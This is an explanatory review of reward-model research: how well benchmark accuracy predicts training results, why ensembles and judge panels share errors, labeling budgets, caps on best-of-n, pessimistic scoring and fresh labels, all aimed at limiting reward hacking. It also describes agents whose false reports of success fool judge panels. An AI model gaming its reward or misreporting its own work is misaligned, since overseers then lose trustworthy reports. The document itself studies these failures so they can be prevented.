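RAFT-3B had the highest accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs, 83%, but recovered only 20% of the gain, the second-lowest share among the ten reward models. Starling's accuracy was 71%. Based on the published figures, the rank correlation between test accuracy and RETA across all ten models is only 0.12. Chen and colleagues suspect that RAFT-3B was trained on the test data. Without RAFT-3B, the correlation is 0.38, which is still low.

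The weak relationship seems to come from the test pairs rather than from accuracy itself. Chen and colleagues calculated accuracy on pairs of the Llama chatbot's own answers, using GPT-4's ratings as the standard. They call this measure untrustworthy because one reward model did well on it and poorly on other measures, but its rank correlation with RETA across the ten reward models is 0.90. Some of that agreement is automatic, since both measures use the same answers and ratings. Even so, the result fits the rule that a reward model's accuracy on one population of answers may not carry over to another.

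Chen and colleagues averaged over many answers because best-of-n results were unstable. Judging a reward model by its second-highest-scoring answer often gave a very different result from judging it by the highest. Averaging makes the measurement steadier, but it also tests weaker selection. Keeping the top quarter of answers corresponds to a KL divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is less than that of best-of-16. When they kept smaller shares, the quality of the answers chosen by three of the ten reward models began to fall. These were answers to general requests for help, so declines may not be confined to programming, although the estimates are noisiest when the share kept is small.

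### From fixed answers to reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues left open whether RETA predicts the results of reinforcement learning. Existing benchmarks often fail to predict them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse performance after training. *RewardBench 2* says high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results. It advises developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model and adapt it to their own chatbot, instead of using the finished model.

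*R-Align* (2026) shows that two AI judges with similar benchmark scores can lead to different results in training. It trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chatbot against two such judges. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while one chatbot kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions, the other's average score collapsed.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's size predicted the results of training against it better than its RewardBench score did. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward partly by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.

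Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors in a reward model are harmless to reinforcement learning and that others help it. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it would do in training. Across three families of models, these usually correlated better with the trained chatbot's performance than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

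## What more raters, more reward models and stopping rules achieve

Averaging several scorers raises reliability, but it removes only the errors that the scorers don't share. Let ρ be the share of one scorer's variance that comes from true quality, and let c be the share of its error variance that all the scorers have in common. Averaging k scorers leaves quality and the common error unchanged and divides the rest of the error variance by k, so

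ρₖ = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ) · (c + (1 − c)/k))

When c is zero, this is the Spearman-Brown formula. For larger c, ρₖ can never exceed ρ/(ρ + (1 − ρ)c). The next table starts from ρ = 0.66 and assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality. Gains are in standard deviations of true quality, and a perfect scorer would gain 1.77.

| Scorers averaged | ρ, no shared error | ρ, half the error variance shared | Best-of-16 gain, half shared |
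| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.57 |

When scorers share half their error variance, the average of an unlimited number of them is exactly as reliable as the average of two independent scorers. Five such scorers provide about three quarters of the possible improvement in ρ.

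A developer cannot detect this limit from how well the scorers agree. The error they share raises the correlation between two of them to 0.83. Someone who took 0.83 as the reliability of one scorer would expect five together to have a reliability of 0.96, but the true figure is 0.76.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone. Suppose every judge gives long answers two extra points. The scores would be the same if long answers really were two points better, so distinguishing the two cases requires outside information about quality. Disagreement among the judges measures only the error they don't share, which averaging would reduce anyway.

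Outside information, such as human labels, is also noisy. If a developer measures every judge's error against the same set of labels, a mistake in a label looks like common error among the judges. Afrin and Shihab propose using a second set of labels whose mistakes are independent of those in the first. The developer measures one judge's errors against the first set and another's against the second, so the label noise drops out of the covariance between the two judges' measured errors.

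Averaging scorers also limits how much quality best-of-n can lose to error. If the averaged error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen answer falls short of the best of the n answers by at most 2√(2v · log n) on average. With sixteen answers, this limit is 3.4 standard deviations for one scorer in the table and 2.6 for the average of five. The bound rules out very little, because the best and worst of sixteen answers are only about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Under the table's assumptions, the shortfall is 0.33 for one scorer and 0.22 for five.

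### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested averaging reward model scores in 2023 with a simulated annotator. The researchers trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped.

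With flipped labels, however, optimizing the average of the five scores still made the gold reward fall eventually. Two more cautious rules prevented this, one by using the lowest of the five scores and the other by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average.

Heavy-tailed error would explain the difference. Suppose the five scorers have independent Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom. A very large error in their average usually comes from one scorer whose own error is five times as large. Averaging therefore makes such errors about 25 times rarer than with a single scorer but leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so quality must still eventually fall. The lowest score is badly inflated only if all five scorers greatly overrate the same answer. If each does so once in 1,000 answers, all five do so once in 10¹⁵. Reward models trained on the same labels aren't fully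 independent, so the real advantage of using the lowest score must be smaller.

Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, consistent with the diminishing returns in the table.

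*Helping or Herding?* used human preferences and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. Its researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and built several reward models on each. They used best-of-n to select summaries of Reddit posts, then had a larger reward model compare these with the starting system's summaries. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons on average. Those selected by an ensemble won 87.3% when its members shared their pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately. Members with the same pretraining evidently shared more of their errors.

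Even reward models that were pretrained separately shared some errors. Lists appeared in about 8% of answers in one preference dataset, but in about half after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. In both cases the members of the ensemble all rewarded the change, so a penalty on disagreement would not have prevented it.

Cautious rules also need the reward models' scores to be comparable. Each model can add a constant to all its scores for a prompt. This doesn't affect which answer has the highest average score across models, but it can change which has the highest minimum. The researchers therefore added a loss term that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

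*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general reason why ensembles help. It proves that if a proxy's scores are close to the gold scores on the original system's answers, the gain from optimizing the proxy carries over to the gold reward. It also derives how fast an ensemble average converges, though errors shared by the ensemble's members still limit how close the average can get to the gold scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems while several language models evaluated its solutions. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

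### Judges that fail on the same cases

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine language models from seven families were. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

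A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculates that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. On two other datasets, the vote did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best judge. For human annotators, the corresponding number of independent votes was between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison favors people because the human majority defined the correct answers, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct.

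In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of computer-using agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing. They tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs that people had labeled as successes or failures. The best judge was right 89.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point better. If three judges that accurate made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

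Two other figures from this study are weaker evidence than they seem. The top judges agreed at a kappa of about 0.71, but two judges that are each right 90% of the time would reach about 0.63 even if their errors were independent, because both are usually right. The researchers also calculate that someone who always knew which judge to trust would be right on 99% of the runs. But there are only two possible verdicts, so that person could reach 100% with one judge that always approves and another that always rejects.

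Two thirds of all errors were approvals of unfinished tasks, and this was every judge's most common mistake. The judges relied heavily on the agent's written account of its own work. Removing that text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed 5% to 7%. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore fool the whole panel, and training against the panel would reward false reports.

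Disagreement is more useful when a developer can discard the difficult cases. Sun, Cheng and colleagues had several strong judges label a large collection of runs, kept the roughly 85% on which the judges agreed, and trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on those runs. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, close to that of much more expensive judges. On the benchmark's hardest cases, it rose from 39.4% to 60.2%, still well below the best judge's 69.7%. This filtering can't remove mistakes that all the judges make.

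Judges with different designs can still make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. In runs from September and October 2026, the language models repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, and 86.5% of those of another, Perplexity's Decider. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%. A jury's median verdict was never clearly more accurate than its best judge.

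Some of these errors may be in the human labels. Several people had rated the cases behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed on 62. The judges' rubrics may also have left out conventions the raters followed. Either fault would look like common error, as Afrin and Shihab's result predicts. But the language models also repeated Jev's errors on some cases where the raters were unanimous, so disagreement among raters can't explain all the shared errors.

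### More raters per pair or more pairs

A developer who pays for human labels must choose between labeling each pair several times and labeling more pairs. OpenAI mostly bought one label per comparison for its summary data, while the HelpSteer2 team collected up to five ratings per answer.

The argument for more pairs starts from the earlier rule that random flips at a rate p cut the information in a label to (1 − 2p)² of a clean label's. Call this fraction q. If raters err independently and equally often on every pair, q is also the correlation between two raters' choices, which equals twice their rate of agreement minus one. Raters who agree on 73% of pairs have a q of 0.46. By the Spearman-Brown formula, k labels on the same pair are together worth about

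kq / (1 + (k − 1)q)

clean labels. Three labels on one pair are worth 0.72 of a clean label, and three labels on separate pairs are worth 1.38.

One label per pair is therefore best if new pairs cost nothing. If a new pair costs as much as a labels, the information per unit of money is highest at

k = √(a · (1 − q)/q)

When q is 0.46, it is worth using about one rater per pair if a pair costs as much as one label, and three if it costs as much as eight. Chatbots generate answers very cheaply, but a prompt that an expert has to write could easily cost more than a label.

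This calculation leaves out several reasons to label a pair more than once. With one label per pair, a developer can't measure how reliable the raters are or find the pairs on which people persistently disagree. The majority of three labels is wrong less often than a single label, so it distorts the gaps between scores less, which matters for KL-penalized training. Labeling test pairs several times also makes them a fairer measure of accuracy.

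The label-flipping experiment of Dubois and colleagues tests part of this choice. Optimization made their system worse when they flipped 25% of about 10,000 labels, but not when they flipped 17.5%. If each label is wrong 25% of the time, the majority of three is wrong only 16% of the time, so labeling every pair three times might have prevented the decline, but it would have taken 30,000 labels. With 10,000, they could have labeled only 3,333 pairs three times. By the formula, those labels would have been worth about 1,700 clean ones, compared with 2,500 for single labels on 10,000 pairs. In theory, then, it is better to label more pairs, but Dubois and colleagues changed the noise without holding the cost constant, so their results can't confirm this.

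### Hedging and caps on n

A developer can also leave the scores as they are and select less strongly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which more optimization lowers true quality, and study ways to stay below it, which they call hedging.

The simplest way to limit optimization is to limit n, the number of answers sampled. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · score), so a lower λ gives high scores less influence. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution, samples one more answer than that number, and returns the highest-scoring answer. For uniformly distributed scores, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score, so it closely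 approximates the optimal solution of KL-penalized reinforcement learning without any training.

The HedgeTune algorithm uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to choose n, λ or the Poisson average. The best choice depends on how true quality changes among high-scoring answers, which reliability doesn't measure. For example, if the error is independent and normal, hedging would only reduce the gain.

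Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded measure of quality, best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. This is true if quality rises with score up to some rank and falls after it, but not for every scorer. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of score and those in the top 0.001%. The highest-scoring of 50 draws is good 95% of the time, the highest-scoring of 5,000 only 6% of the time, and the highest-scoring of a million almost always. The example is artificial, but it shows that a developer can't assume the first peak is the highest.

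In their split-half test of 65 combinations of task and reward model, Gui and colleagues capped n only where the top-scoring answers in one half of the prompts were worse than average. Compared with always using best-of-32, this raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six they capped.

A version of soft best-of-n that uses only the ranks of the scores gained 0.68 points on average and also 9.2 points on those six. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance. For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, the best cap was n = 1, which means not using the reward model. Setting a cap also requires answers whose correctness is known.

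### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

Hedging weakens selection regardless of which scores are likely to be wrong. Pessimistic scoring is meant to identify doubtful scores and lower them. Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic method in 2025 that limits how far selection can move from the original system's distribution. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block argue that this method is too conservative because it penalizes unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly.

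They instead estimate uncertainty for each answer. They train a small network on the chatbot's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The prediction tends to be poor for answers unlike those in the training data, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score. They tested this on a small Llama chatbot with up to 512 draws. The next table gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

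| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, choosing answers by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score. Much of the improvement on those benchmarks came from relying less on a poor reward model. The small network had trained only on GSM8K questions, so it evidently learned something about typical answers that carries over to other tasks.

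Training the network requires prompts and the chatbot's own answers but no human labels. The developer must still choose the penalty's weight, and a few answers with known correctness would help, because final accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 72.5% with a small weight to 81.0% with a large one. The method also assumes that inaccurate scores tend to occur on unfamiliar answers. If a reward model overrates ordinary long answers, the network will predict their representations well and the penalty won't correct the error.

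In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build uncertainty into a single reward model, which avoids the extra compute of running an ensemble. Their model describes each answer by a few non-negative factors and learns a probability distribution for each factor and its weight. Training favors solutions that use few factors, which should discourage the model from relying on incidental features such as length. They report substantially less overoptimization than with other reward models. But if raters consistently prefer longer answers, favoring few factors does not push the model to ignore length.

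### Fresh labels during training

A developer can also collect new labels on the optimized system's answers and retrain the reward model during training. If optimization has led to very long answers that the reward model overrates, raters see those answers and can reject them. The original dataset can't provide this correction if it contains hardly any such answers. New labels therefore address the cause that Gao and colleagues considered most important, a reward model's mistakes on answers unlike its training data. The developer doesn't need to know the shape of the error distribution in advance.

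Retraining also changes errors that would otherwise stay fixed. In the earlier example with a ρ of 0.66 and 2 nats, the true gain was 1.62 standard deviations with fixed error and 2.00 with redrawn error. If frequent retraining redrew half the error variance each time and left the other half unchanged, the gain would approach 1.78. Averaging an unlimited number of scorers that share half their error variance has the same limit.

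New labels become less informative as the answers improve and grow more alike. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 80% of easy pairs of summaries and 65% of hard ones. If agreement fell from 80% to 65% as the answers improved, each label would provide half as much information, according to the formula for q, and the developer would need about twice as many labels.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* leaves open whether ensembles help as much when developers periodically retrain their reward models on fresh human data, as Anthropic did for its 2022 assistant. Neither ensembles nor retraining corrects an error that the raters share. For example, further rounds of data collection under the same instructions would not have fixed Anthropic's harmlessness data, which rarely included a good reply to a harmful request.
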